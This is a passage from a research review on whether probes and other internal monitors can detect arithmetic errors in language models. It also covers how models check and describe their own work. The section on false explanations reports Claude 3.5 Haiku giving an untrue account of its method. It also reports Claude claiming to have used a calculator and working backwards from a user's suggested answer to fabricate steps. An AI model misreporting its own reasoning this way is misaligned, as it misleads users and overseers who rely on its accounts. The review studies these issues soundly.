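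Two single digits make at most 100 pairs, few enough for a probe to memorize. Three-digit sums have far more, but a probe for the hundreds digit needs only the two hundreds digits and the carry. In Sun and colleagues' sums, the hundreds digits form just 36 pairs. The layer-5 control shows that their probes did not memorize these combinations from the early layers, but it can't rule this out for the late layers, where they got their best results.

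Changing the operation gives a better test of whether the model has computed a result. If it has, the sum should stand out in its activity on additions and the difference on subtractions. Merin measured how much of the variation in activity the sum and the difference each explained, after removing what the separate digits could explain. One token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the result, the activity showed this pattern. Three tokens earlier, the difference stood out for both operations, so it is unclear whether the model had computed anything by then. Sun and colleagues took their readings directly before the answer, where the model is more likely to have computed a result.

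Evidence also comes from counting, a task with no operands to add. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested seven models that counted the items in a list correctly between 30% and 89% of the time. On the lists that a model miscounted, a linear probe at the last layer identified the true count 85–96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a control with shuffled labels. However, a list's length in tokens is a strong clue to its count, and the probe failed on counts outside its training range.

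Whether the model or the probe finishes the calculation matters in practice, although in principle a monitor only needs to raise correct alarms. A probe that has learned to add small numbers may fail on larger ones, and any calculator can add exactly. An internal signal is therefore useful only if it adds information beyond the numbers in the prompt.

### Wrong answers or hard sums

Sun and colleagues balanced their set by digit and by correctness but not by difficulty, so a detector could score well just by recognising hard sums. Errors in sums like these tend to occur in particular kinds of sum. In Gemma-7B, Baeumel and colleagues found that most errors in the hundreds digit came when the tens digits added up to 9, which happens in 10% of random sums.

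Suppose Gemma 2 2B made all of its errors on such sums. A rule that flagged every such sum, without looking inside the model, would catch every error and wrongly flag about 9% of the correct answers. On a balanced set, with as many wrong answers as correct ones, it would be right about 95% of the time, the same as the best detectors. If a quarter of the errors were on other sums, it would still be right about 83% of the time.

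Balancing causes a related problem for the true-digit probe. If all the errors came from sums with doubtful carries, more than 90% of those sums in the balanced set would be errors, because balancing removes most of the sums the model gets right. A probe could then do well by reading the digit the model is most likely to output and choosing the adjacent digit whenever the carry looks doubtful. On ordinary sums, the model usually gets even doubtful carries right, so this method would cause more errors than it fixed.

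The detectors' failure in the early layers suggests that they did not learn such a rule from the operands' digits. But by the later layers the model has an estimate of the carry, and a probe might use it to tell how close the sum is to a boundary. If close-carry errors behave like independent coin flips, as Bie and colleagues found in some models, the operands can be used to predict how likely an error is, but not whether the model will make one this time. An internal detector should therefore be tested on whether it can separate right answers from wrong ones among equally risky sums.

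### Errors that shade into correct answers

Wen and colleagues, who explain carry errors as noise in a continuous carry potential, extended the probing to every digit of a long sum. They had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers. The table gives the accuracy of logistic probes on the last of the model's 36 layers, just before the model wrote the fifth digit. They balanced the data for each probe.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
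|---|---|
| Digit the model will write | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column total, without the carry | 98.60% |
| Carry into the column | 96.84% |
| True digit | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the model's digit is right or wrong | 82.41% |

Whether the answer is correct is the hardest thing to decode from the model's internal activity. This may be partly because a logistic probe can't easily compare two digits, as an MLP can. Another reason, according to Wen and colleagues, is that the internal states behind errors have no distinctive feature.

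In their picture of the final layer, the model's states form ten clusters, one for each digit it could write. Each cluster contains separate strands for a carry of 0, 1 and 2. When a column's digits add up to 11, the right digit is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the carry, and the states for all such columns form a path through those three clusters. Most wrong answers lie on the thin stretches between clusters, where the carry potential is close to a whole number.

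Correct answers with a doubtful carry lie on the same stretches of the path as errors. Errors become more common along the path and then less common again, with no point where correct answers stop and errors begin. A detector can only set a threshold somewhere along the path, and any threshold will flag some correct answers and miss some errors. The picture reduces 2,560 dimensions to two, which can distort distances, but Wen and colleagues found the same ordering by carry potential when they measured distances in the full space.

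In a minority of errors, the model got the column total wrong, whether or not it also got the carry wrong, and its states were scattered and followed no path. A detector built around the carry could miss these errors, although they may be easier than carry errors to recognise in another way.

In Qwen3-4B, the probes could read almost nothing about the digit the model was working on until layer 24, where their accuracy jumped for both the true digit and the digit the model went on to write. The model's final read-out, applied to the same layers, revealed little about the digit until about layer 30. A monitor could therefore read the coming digit about six layers before the read-out shows it, but only after two-thirds of the forward pass.

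### Correcting the flagged digits

Sun and colleagues then tested whether flagging likely errors can help the model correct itself. They ran their MLP detector, trained on bare sums, on 685 steps from the word problems. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. The full set had roughly equal numbers of right and wrong steps. If exactly half were wrong, the detector missed about 165 errors. If instead its accuracy was 85%, as in the earlier test, it missed about 80.

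After each alarm, the researchers added a short message to the text, such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:", and had the model complete the equation again. With each of the two best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). With a longer message that suggested adding the numbers step by step, it corrected only 11 errors. Most of the messages left all 22 correct steps intact, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The detector was much better at finding errors than the model was at fixing them. An alarm doesn't indicate which digit is wrong or what it should be.

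Wen and colleagues tried to repair the digit directly. Their method uses two probes on the final layer, one for the last digit of the column total and one for the carry potential, and checks the model's next digit against them. In 123+392+136, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the carry potential entering that column is 1.51. If the probes read 5 and 1.5, the carry must be 1 and the digit must be 6. If the model is about to write 7, the method replaces it with 6.

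The probe for the potential is imprecise, so the method allows a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a reading of 1.95 could represent any value from 1.85 to 2.05, so the carry could be 1 or 2. The method then accepts either 6 or 7 and doesn't change the model's digit. This protects correct digits, but it also keeps the method from correcting carry errors where they are most common.

They compared this two-probe check with two simpler approaches. A replacement probe reads the true digit and always replaces the model's digit with it. Re-prompting adds a message like those of Sun and colleagues and has the model write the digit again. The table shows the share of digits and of whole answers that were right. The check used a tolerance of 0.1.

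| Model and task | Measure | No correction | Re-prompting | Replacement probe | Two-probe check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three 10-digit numbers | Digits | 86.26% | 79.90% | 89.13% | 89.56% |
| | Whole answers | 28.1% | 26.1% | 30.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, three 10-digit numbers | Digits | 72.86% | 71.41% | 84.99% | 84.92% |
| | Whole answers | 31.7% | 32.1% | 37.8% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, three 12-digit numbers | Digits | 93.29% | 88.06% | 95.47% | 94.62% |
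| | Whole answers | 56.3% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% |

On Qwen3-4B, the check beat the replacement probe by less than half a percentage point per digit. On Qwen3-8B, the replacement probe corrected 42% of the wrong digits, while the check corrected 26%. These results support the idea that a better answer can often be read from the final layer, but they give little reason to prefer a method built on the carry theory.

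On sums not selected for errors, the replacement probe corrected only 32% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and made 2.4% of the right ones wrong. So the true-digit probe's 94.85% accuracy comes mostly from digits the model also gets right.

The tolerance makes a large difference. Without it, the check corrected 44% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits but changed 6% of the right ones, and the share of fully correct answers fell to 23.2%, lower than before the check was applied. The check was also not especially good at fixing carry errors. At the fifth digit, it fixed 96 of 657 off-by-one errors (about 15%) and 12 of 48 other errors (25%).

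Qwen3-4B's final layer holds the column total reliably and the carry less so. Digit accuracy rose to 96.0% when Wen and colleagues supplied the true carry and kept the probe for the column total, but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true column total and kept the probe for the carry. A monitor could not reach 96.0% on its own, because the true carry depends on all the columns to the right, and a program that can supply it has already done most of the sum.

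Re-prompting corrected 0.08% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B, 8% in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Gemma-3-4B, but digit accuracy fell in all three models. Wen and colleagues suggest that the stored activity from the first attempt continues to influence the second. Their test had the model redo one digit in the middle of a number, whereas Sun and colleagues had it redo a whole equation. Both versions corrected less than a fifth of the errors.

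### How regular the number pattern is

An irregular encoding of the result may also warn of an error. Štefánik and colleagues, whose wave-based probes read numbers in ordinary text, also trained probes to read the correct result of a calculation while the model was working on it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes found the correct result more often before correct answers than before errors. In Llama 3 1B, the wave pattern for results was visibly cleaner for addition than for multiplication, which is harder for the model. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the pattern's regularity may determine whether the answer is right.

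A wrong answer can have a perfectly regular wave pattern, so the probe results do not quite show that an irregular pattern signals an error. If a model subtracts 68 from 226 and cleanly encodes 168, a probe will fail to find 158 even though the waves are regular. To use irregularity as a warning, a monitor would have to measure it without knowing the correct answer, which Štefánik and colleagues always used as their reference.

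They also counted how often the correct result appeared somewhere in Llama 3.2 3B even though the model answered wrongly.

| | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that were right | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Wrong answers where some layer's probe read the correct result | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Right answers where no layer's probe read it | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

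The 94.4% for division counts a success at any layer, but a monitor would get a different reading from each layer, with no indication of which was correct. For multiplication, the probes missed the correct result at every layer in a quarter of the cases the model got right, so their failure to find it is weak evidence of an error. The subtraction figure is based on very few errors.

Changing a model's internal activity can change its answer. When Štefánik and colleagues shifted the activity towards the pattern for the correct result, they fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors, depending on the model and layer. They applied the shift only to calculations the model had got wrong, and chose the best strength for each layer. They also needed to know the correct result, so the method can't repair errors when the answer is unknown.

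Removing a layer doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Bolton and colleagues identified the layers of Llama 3.2 3B that most often turned a correct result from the previous layer into a wrong one, and deleted them one at a time. Accuracy improved in four of six trials. In the only multiplication trial that improved, it rose from 90.4% to 92.9%. They propose looking for ways to restore a regular pattern without knowing the answer, which would also give a monitor something to measure.

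### Errors in the computational graph

All of these methods read a vector at one position. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how parts of the network influence one another while it writes a step. The researchers first replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B with layers built from features, as Lindsey and colleagues did in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each replacement layer has 131,072 features, of which only 128 are active at a time.

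For each step, they traced influence backwards from the output scores through the active features to the input tokens, which gives an attribution graph. They summarized the graph with statistics such as the number of active features, how strongly those features fire, which layers they are in and how densely they connect. They trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

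The arithmetic test used expressions with single-digit numbers and up to ten operations, such as (7*((5+9)+7)). Llama simplified them in written steps, and 1.2% of the steps were wrong. Zhao and colleagues measured each detector's performance with AUROC, the chance, in percent, that it gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. "Energy" is the best method that uses only the model's output scores.

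| Method | Arithmetic expressions | GSM8K word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, after the step is written | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Graph, before the step is written | 86.0 | 70.3 |
| Energy | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| MLP probe | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| Logistic probe | 54.2 | 55.9 |

The second row is the relevant one for early warning, because a reading taken after the step can reflect the written answer as well as the calculation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* avoids a similar problem by excluding probes for a result's digits at tokens where those digits already appear. Even before the step, the graph predicted arithmetic errors well, but catching 95% of the wrong steps meant also flagging 48% of the right ones.

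The plain probes did hardly better than guessing, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' results. However, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activity over a whole step, while Sun and colleagues read it at the equals sign. The two studies probably also differ in the kind of error they probe. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Llama had worked out that 5+9 is 14 and then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98. The multiplication is correct, but Llama should have added the last 7 before multiplying, so this is a set-up error and not a calculation error. With single-digit numbers, many of the wrong steps may be of this kind, which a probe for digits would not detect.

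In that example, the graph pointed to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7, then went on to reach the correct final answer, 147. They fixed another error, a misread minus sign, by strengthening a feature. These two cases show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they would work.

The detector did not transfer between tasks. When trained on arithmetic expressions, it scored only 57 on the word problems, and when trained on word problems, it scored 55 on arithmetic expressions. Training on all the tasks together raised the scores back to about 91 and 71, so one detector can cover several tasks if it is trained on examples of each. When the researchers plotted the graph statistics, wrong steps also fell within the range of right ones, much as Wen and colleagues found for carries. Zhao and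 colleagues describe the method as too computationally intensive to be a practical verifier.

### Multiplication, free text and larger models

The best detection results come from addition, and there are reasons to doubt that they extend to multiplication. Errors in products do not cluster around carry boundaries, so a detector that measures how close a calculation is to a carry would have little useful information. Bolton and colleagues propose probing whether a model's activations still encode whether a digit is odd or even when they no longer encode the digit itself. If they do, a monitor might compare that parity with the parity of the digit the model is about to write. This check would not help with Qwen3.5-2B, whose wrong tens digits nearly always have the right parity.

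Juan and colleagues found that a model narrows a product down from a rough size to a small set of candidates and then to an exact number. It passes through several intermediate states, unlike the single stable form they found for sums. When they changed one of these states in the late layers, they had almost perfect control over that state but much less over the final answer. A probe for multiplication would therefore have to read the right state at the right layer, and even a correct reading might not predict the model's answer.

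Ordinary text makes probing harder because the effect of one digit on a model's activity is small next to everything else that varies between questions. Merin changed one digit of a number in word problems and found a clear trace of the change in the activity at the last token of the prompt. When a probe could compare versions of the same question that differed only in that digit, it read the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three of four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. An ordinary probe, which gets one question at a time, read it 12–27% of the time. Training on more than 45,000 questions raised this to 52% at best. This difficulty may be part of the reason Sun and colleagues' detectors dropped to 72% on free text.

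Sun, Wen, Zhao and their colleagues all worked with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Better models also make fewer errors to learn from. A model that makes one error in 100,000 short sums would have to do more than 300 million sums to make as many errors as Gemma 2 2B made in 320,000.

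## Why models miss their own errors and misdescribe their method

The detectors that Sun and colleagues trained could usually predict when Gemma 2 2B was about to write a wrong digit, yet the model still wrote it. This is partly because the detectors worked well only in the late layers, when little of the forward pass remained to correct the error. Once written, the digit becomes input to every later pass, so the model can still correct it, but only if it detects that the digit is wrong.

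### Consistency heads and the validation gap

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge worked solutions to one-line story problems that add two single-digit numbers. Each prompt gave an equation and a final answer, and the model had to call the solution valid or invalid. The researchers inserted the errors themselves. All four models completed the equations correctly every time, so they could do the sums they were checking.

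Whether a model detected an error depended on whether the two written results disagreed. They disagree in "5+8=16, so Jane has 13 apples" but agree in "5+8=16, so Jane has 16 apples", where both are wrong. The table shows how often each model rejected the wrong solution and also accepted the correct version of the same problem, so a model that accepted everything would score zero.

| Model | Wrong equation, right final answer | Same wrong number in both places |
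|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the difference to attention heads they call consistency heads. One of them, in layer 12 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, strongly links a digit of the final answer to the digit in the same place in the equation's result if the two digits match. If the two numbers are 16 and 13, it links the 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both are 16, it links both pairs of digits, just as it does if both are 13, so its activity can't be used to tell a repeated error from a correct solution.

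To test whether these heads matter, the researchers gave the model a prompt with 16 in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with those from a prompt where only the equation was wrong, and the model then detected many more of the errors. But they had to multiply the inserted patterns by about three, so the heads may have less influence at their normal strength.

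The models computed their own result too late to compare it with the written 16. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads had run. In a transformer, heads at layer 12 can read earlier tokens only as they stood at that layer, so they can't use a result from layer 22 unless the model has written it down.

Bertolazzi and colleagues artificially supplied the missing connection by copying the activity at layer 22 on the "1" of "16", where the model has worked out which digit should come next, and adding it to layer 1 on the "6". This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points. The same kind of transfer significantly improved the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, but Llama 3.2 3B did not match their gains. Phi-3-Mini was the only model whose middle layers held much readable information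 about the sum, which may be why it caught the most repeated errors without the transfer.

If this account is right, a model should catch more errors when it writes the sum out again. The new result then enters the network at the first layer, like any other token, and the middle layers can compare it with the old one. The experiments don't test this directly. They also cover only small models, and only errors inserted into sums that the models could do perfectly.

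### A correct answer with a false explanation

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got "95" for 36+59. Its explanation was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Its circuit had instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. The researchers traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to carrying there.

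Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes to training the mismatch between how a model calculates and how it says it does. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written. It learns to calculate without such a guide, because training adjusts the network towards the right digits whatever method produces them.

Haiku's account of its method is false, but its answer of 95 is right, and the school method would have given the same answer. When Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 in writing, it set out the school method correctly but added 558 and 4340 wrongly. We therefore can't judge an answer by whether the model's account of its method is accurate. A false account matters more for predicting where errors will occur. Haiku's description suggests that it would fail by forgetting a carry, while its circuit suggests that it would fail when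 its size estimate is too far off.

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Steps written before an answer can influence it, but the model may still invent them. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of 23423, which it can't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have used a calculator, but they found no trace of any calculation. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which is about 0.76 (in radians). When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

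### When written steps determine the result

Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by changing the step and seeing whether the result changes. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that they had fine-tuned to multiply digit by digit. The model was nearly always right when it wrote out the steps, but without them it began to struggle at products of two three-digit numbers. In one problem, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The model then wrote 59,471, the result the altered carry requires, instead of the correct 59,451.

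In another problem, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in a step that multiplied 7,967 by 1. The next written digit changed as expected, but the model still gave the partial product as 7,967. It had apparently copied the number and ignored the digits it had just worked out. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason a change had no effect. Written steps therefore seem to constrain the result when the model can't get it any other way, but they may not when it can take a shortcut. This model had learned to multiply using these particular steps, so a general-purpose model might depend less on its own.

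A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer either. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Seven contained numerical or algebraic errors that didn't affect the conclusion, and eight contained errors that the model repaired or made while exploring an idea. The argument for the answer failed in only two.

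Anyone can still check the steps, because the line "558 + 4340 = 4858" is false whether or not it reflects what happened inside the network.

### Probability, stated confidence and repeated answers

Someone without access to a model's activations can still look for signs of error in its output. The simplest method is to check the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Another is to ask the model for a confidence rating, or to ask it whether the answer is true and read the probability of "true". A method that takes more computation is to have the model solve the problem several times and see how often the answers agree.

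Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared these signals with a linear probe on the same 200 competition maths problems. Qwen2.5-3B worked through the problems step by step and got about half of them right. The probe read the model's activity at the last token of each finished solution. The scores are AUROC in percent, where guessing gives 50.

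| Signal | Extra cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One forward pass, with access to activations | 95.3 |
| Agreement among five solutions | Five times the writing | 82.3 |
| Probability of "true" | One question | 72.1 |
| Probability of the solution's tokens | None | 67.6 |
| Stated confidence | One question | 67.4 |

The model's stated confidence did poorly at distinguishing wrong solutions from right ones because it was nearly always high, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

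The probe's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. The same method scored only 72 to 81 on new problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 80 in a separate test of Qwen2.5-3B on 89 problems. The problems also varied in difficulty, so a probe could score well by detecting hard ones.

Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues removes that advantage. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the probe picked the one it rated least likely to be wrong. All 12 answer the same question, so differences in difficulty can't affect the choice. The probe's picks were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. The highest possible score was 88%, the share of problems with at least one right solution. On average, wrong solutions got higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem, but in Qwen2.5-14B the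 difference was very small.

This may also help explain why Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to improve the model's reasoning. Removing the probe's error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Inserting activations from a correct solution into another attempt lowered accuracy, to zero at one setting. They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of a calculation but does not control it. A signal that mostly tracks how hard a problem is would behave the same way.

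Competition problems involve much more than arithmetic. On the bracketed expressions that Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, output scores detected errors better than plain probes but worse than attribution graphs. Neither comparison covers long standalone sums, which provide most of the evidence on wrong digits.

Token probability should be a better guide to errors in a single digit than in a whole solution, which is mostly words. Wen and colleagues found that most wrong digits in long sums arise where the model's state lies between two neighbouring digits, so both digits should get substantial probability. A low probability for the digit the model writes would then flag an uncertain carry, whether or not the model got it right. It might miss a misaligned sum, because a model adding the wrong columns may have no uncertain carry.

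Asking a model the same question several times should also expose a doubtful carry, since random sampling would sometimes choose one digit and sometimes the other. But agreement between the answers is falsely reassuring when every attempt contains the same mistake. If a model mistakenly takes last year's price of £49 from a document, it may give the same wrong bill of £1,764 all five times it is asked.

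### Asking a model to review an answer

Models are worse at correcting an error in their own text than the same error in somebody else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted mistakes into solutions and presented each one in two ways: as part of a user's message, or as something the model had already written. The blind spot is the share of the correcting ability that disappears in the second case:

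$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

If a model recovers from 56% of errors in a user's message but only 36% of the same errors in its own text, its blind spot is about 35%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on tasks ranging from trivial sums to multi-step problems.

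Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted. Tsui suggests that this is because the example answers in their training data contain almost no corrections. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

These figures come from inserted errors, which are easier to correct than a model's own. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

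In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, five models reviewed their own answers without extended thinking. This improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. A quarter of the successful fixes corrected calculation errors, but some of the worsened answers had new calculation errors or needless changes to rounding.

A model can be good at spotting its errors without becoming more accurate. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that five models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on one multiple-choice task, yet their accuracy hardly changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then changes 5% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. It loses four right answers and changes five wrong ones. If a third of those five changes are correct, it gains fewer than two right answers.

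Calculation slips may be the easiest errors for a model to fix by reviewing its work. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) finds that slips made up 62% of the errors of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, but only 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of review, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer slips, so a larger share of their errors are in how they set up the problem, and review helps less with those.

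Using a second model as the checker avoids the blind spot a model has for its own text, but not the other weaknesses. In the experiments on consistency heads, the models judged text they had not written and still accepted most repeated errors. Giving the checker the correct final answer helps only if the solution's own answer is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* finds that having the correct answer did not help a monitoring model find faulty steps in solutions that reached that answer.

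A checker from a different model family may make different mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did in the tests by Bie and colleagues. Training can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much better at judging solutions, including those of other models, after they practised judging their own.

### How often rechecking finds an error

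Reasoning models often recheck their work without being asked. In Tsui's tests, they had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91% of the errors inserted into its own text, and Qwen3-14B recovered from 84% with its thinking mode on and 12% with it off. This is the best evidence that training can make models check their work routinely.

Models correct far fewer of their own errors when they recheck their work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They studied the models' reflections, meaning the reasoning a model produces after its first answer and before it finishes thinking. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up 17–48% of the tokens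 and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Checks that models make while solving a problem have a similar record. In Long, Jiang and colleagues' *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), GPT-5 classified the reasoning steps of four models on competition problems. Between 85% and 95% of the models' rechecks only confirmed an earlier result.

Those percentages make rechecking look worse than it is. Most steps are right, so even a perfect checker would mostly confirm them. Neither study gives the share of errors that rechecking catches, which is what a user needs to know. Kang and colleagues also leave out every error that a model fixed before reaching its first answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) does examine wrong answers, and finds that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five, all by changing the format.

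Errors in a model's own final answers are a hard test of whether it can catch mistakes, because it has already missed them in any checks it made while working. The model may also repeat the mistake when it recalculates.

Reasoning models do contain some information about these errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's intermediate answers were correct, and it was highly accurate. When they used the probe to stop the model once it had a correct answer, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Without the probe, the model kept checking answers that were already right.

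Models can fix some of the errors they miss if something else points them out. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, used an ordinary algebra program to test each equation as a model wrote it. When an equation failed, they added a note that the line was wrong, with the values of its two sides but not the correct step. Accuracy on symbolic maths problems rose from 62.4% to 68.0% in Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% in Gemma 4 12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% in Qwen3-4B. Among answers in which the program found a faulty equation, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, so most of the answers that would have been wrong without the note were still wrong with it.

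## What an internal error detector must do to be useful

When an algebra program flagged faulty equations in the experiment by Elimelech and colleagues, models corrected some mistakes that they had otherwise left in place. An internal detector would raise the same kind of alarm from the model's activations, without redoing the calculation. The case for using one rests on five premises:

1. Calculation errors leave a trace in the model's activations.
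2. A fixed detector, trained once and then left unchanged, can read that trace.
3. The detector still works on other operations, formats and models.
4. Enough of its alarms are right at the rate at which the model really makes errors.
5. An alarm leads to an action that improves the answer.

### Whether errors leave a readable trace

There is good evidence that addition errors leave a trace inside small open models. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's best detector was right 95.4% of the time on a balanced set of right and wrong answers from Gemma 2 2B, although part of that accuracy may come from recognising hard sums. The evidence for multiplication is limited.

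Set-up errors are a larger gap in what an arithmetic error detector can catch. If a model correctly multiplies the wrong numbers, its activity contains no calculation error to find. Of the errors Llama 3.1 8B made in the medical calculations that Wang and colleagues analysed, a perfect detector of arithmetic errors would have caught only 17%.

A fixed detector can pick up the trace, but imperfectly. In Qwen3-4B, correct answers with a doubtful carry look much like wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues' probe for telling right digits from wrong ones was 82% accurate on balanced data.

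### Symbols, words and code

An assistant may be given the same sum as a formula, a sentence or a line of Python. The best reason to hope that one detector could cover all three is a July 2026 study by Naganna and colleagues, which found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for each format. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in the later layers, about 100 to 500 per layer, and held the others at their average activity, the models kept nearly all of their ability to add and subtract. Silencing the shared neurons severely damaged that ability, while silencing the same number of random neurons had very little effect.

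The answer also became readable at the same depth whether the problem was in symbols, words or code. In Llama 3 8B, the first layer where probes identified it more than half the time was layer 19 of 32 in each format. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each format, so this doesn't show that a single probe would work on all three.

A neuron shared across formats doesn't always respond to the same thing in each one. Naganna and colleagues classified these neurons by the kind of rule they follow, such as responding to a range of results or to a remainder. In Llama 3 8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same classification in all three formats, but only 20% of the shared multiplication neurons did. A probe gives each input a fixed weight, so it could misread a neuron whose role changes with the format.

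The study did not test an error detector, and it selected neurons using only problems the models got right. Direct tests of transfer have had mixed results. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's detectors, trained on bare sums, were about 85% accurate on equations in word problems. Zhao and colleagues' attribution-graph detector did little better than guessing when moved between bracketed expressions and word problems.

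### Other kinds of question

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more widely. They trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then tested each probe on the other six. Two of the datasets were mathematical, SVAMP (simple arithmetic questions) and GSM8K (harder word problems). The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and those from Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

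Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions. Most other combinations of datasets did much worse, and the mathematical and biological datasets differed from the rest. A detector trained to recognise wrong answers about history would therefore be poor at detecting wrong sums.

Azizian and colleagues attribute this to geometry. A linear probe is a direction in activation space, and they describe the directions for different tasks as nearly orthogonal, or at right angles. That overstates the separation, because they apply the term to any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5, an angle of more than 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would almost always be within a few degrees of a right angle, so a pair near that limit is much more similar than chance would produce. Probes with more similar directions did transfer better, but similarity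 accounted for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer separation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions had cosine similarities with one another below 0.15 in absolute value. The directions overlapped more in Gemma 2 2B. None of the questions involved arithmetic.

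More varied training data helped only when it included the target task. Probes that Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets did badly on the seventh, and a more complex detector with 16 small networks did no better. Probes trained on all seven came close to the specialised ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same with attribution graphs. One detector may therefore be able to cover many tasks if its developers have labelled errors from each.

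A stricter threshold can't make up for missing training data. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep probes from accepting more than 30% of the wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method cut the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers, so an error detector that used it would falsely flag the other 76%.

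### Finding the calculation in ordinary text

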